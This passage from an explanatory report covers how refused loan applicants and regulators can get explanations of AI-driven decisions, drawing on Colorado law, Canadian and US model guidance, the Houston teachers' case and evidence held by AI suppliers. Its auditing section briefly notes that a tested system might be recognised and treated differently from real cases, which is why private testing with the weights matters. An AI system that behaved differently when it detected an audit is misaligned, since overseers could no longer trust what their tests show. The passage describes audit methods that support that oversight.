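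Some states have tried to add to these duties. A law that Colorado passed in 2024 would have given people refused by a high-risk AI system a statement of the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where feasible. The legislature postponed the law to June 2026 and then took up the subject again in SB26-189, so lenders can't rely on the 2024 text alone to determine what they must provide to applicants there.

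In bank supervision, the bank answers to a regulator, and the applicant usually plays no part. In April 2026, new guidance replaced the 2011 guidance on models, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. Under the new guidance, an examiner could ask the bank how it tested the scoring model, but the guidance doesn't cover the payslip reader.

Canada is taking a broader approach. Its financial regulator's Guideline E-23 takes effect on 1 May 2027 and treats AI methods as models, so it would probably cover both the scoring model and the payslip reader. Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, says banks and insurers have under a year to prove how their AI makes decisions. The guideline covers how institutions manage the risks of their models, but it doesn't give refused applicants a right to an explanation.

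### Teachers who could not check their scores

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston ISD* (2017), teachers wanted to check a calculation, much as CK did. The Houston school district rated them partly on how far their pupils' test results were above or below a statistical prediction. A private company, SAS, calculated the ratings with software it kept secret, and the district used them in deciding whom to dismiss. The teachers' union and several teachers sued.

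In deciding whether the case should go to trial, the court accepted that teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores, and that a teacher could lose their job because of an error in the data or the code. The district didn't verify the scores itself. The teachers' own expert couldn't reproduce them, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would get. Correcting one teacher's score could also change the scores of others.

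The court therefore let the claim about unfair procedure go forward. It rejected the claim that using the scores was irrational, since a public body may use an imperfect measure that is reasonably related to its aims. The judge suggested that the right remedy for the secrecy would be to end the policy and keep the company's trade secrets protected. The EU court would instead have a judge or an authority examine the secret material.

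The ruling did not decide whether any score was wrong or whether the district had violated the teachers' rights, and neither question went to trial. The two sides settled in October 2017, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

SAS could presumably have reproduced the scores by running the same software on the same data. That wouldn't have shown whether the data and the code were right, which is what the teachers wanted to know. The case rests on the US Constitution's guarantee of fair procedure, which binds public bodies but generally not private banks. The case therefore matters more to a public agency that lends money or decides on benefits than to the invented bank.

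### Evidence held by someone else

The Houston school district couldn't check the scores it relied on because it had bought them from another company. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, argue that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence. Companies that buy an AI service often log what they send and receive, but they may not log the model version, the retrieved documents, the settings, or any later processing that shaped the result.

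If the bank rents its payslip reader, more than one company holds evidence about the refusal. The bank has the payslip, its own instructions, the income figure the reader returned, and the scoring model. The supplier has the reader's weights, the exact version that ran, and the results of its tests. If the supplier rents its servers, another company may hold the hardware records. The applicant has a contract only with the bank.

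Ojewale and colleagues describe a similar case in medicine. A hospital group uses a vendor's language model to draft visit notes and later finds that some patients with abnormal test results got follow-up care late. To learn whether the model left out recommendations, investigators need to know which version and instructions were active, how these changed, and how often doctors accepted the drafts with few edits. In many organisations this evidence is spread across the vendor's documents, the health record system and emails.

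The duty to explain can fall on a company other than the one that dealt with the person. In CK's case, the phone operator refused the contract, but the authority ordered the credit-scoring company to explain. In an earlier judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA (2023), the EU court held that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An applicant refused because of a bought-in credit score could therefore ask the company that calculated it for an explanation. This argument is harder to apply to the supplier of a payslip reader, because the reader only reports an income and the bank's own system does the scoring.

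The AI Act leaves a gap here because it requires each organisation to keep only the logs under its control. The bank can close much of this gap with a contract that requires the supplier to identify the version that produced each reading, announce changes, keep its own logs for an agreed period, and answer questions from the bank's auditors. Ojewale and colleagues recommend that, when an organisation selects a model, it record the model's name and release, how it obtained the model, and any restrictions on its use. A bank that first asks for these details after a complaint may find that the supplier no longer has them.

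### What auditors can learn from outputs, logs and weights

An auditor who can see only outputs can learn a lot by submitting invented applications. If a higher income never hurts an applicant, the auditor can find the income at which a refusal becomes an approval by repeatedly halving the range. For incomes from 0 to 10,000, finding it to within 1 takes 14 applications. Pairs of applications that differ only in gender can reveal discrimination, and payslips with known incomes can reveal misreadings.

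Rare faults are harder to find this way. If the reader fails on one payslip in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 random tests to bring the chance of missing the fault below 5%. The auditor also can't be sure that the system being tested is the one that handled the applicant in September, or that the bank treats test applications like real ones.

Logs cover only real cases, so an auditor can use them to check how the bank treated its applicants, but not how the system would have treated anyone else.

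With the weights, the feature code and the settings, an auditor can run any number of test applications privately, so the bank can't recognise them and behave differently. The auditor can also repeat the original decision, examine the model's internal values and check whether a supplier ran the model it named. Access to code may still not be enough to reproduce a result, as the Houston expert found. The auditor would also need the bank's repayment records to judge the 0.60 cut-off.

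Authorities differ in what they can demand to see. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can demand all the information it needs for its work, from both the bank and a supplier that processes data for it. Under the AI Act, the authorities that supervise high-risk systems can see source code only if they need it and checks based on data and documents have failed or proved insufficient. The 2026 amendment let the EU's AI Office order access to AI systems and explanations of them, appoint outside auditors and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Those powers are aimed mainly at companies that provide general-purpose models, so they are more likely to affect the supplier of the payslip reader than the bank.

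An equality body that suspected the bank of discrimination would have to ask the supervising authority for documents kept under the AI Act, and the authority would get them from the bank or the supplier if necessary. The equality body could still ask the bank directly if other laws give it that power. These provisions give the applicant no right to inspect the models, so the applicant would have to persuade one of these bodies, or a court, to inspect them.
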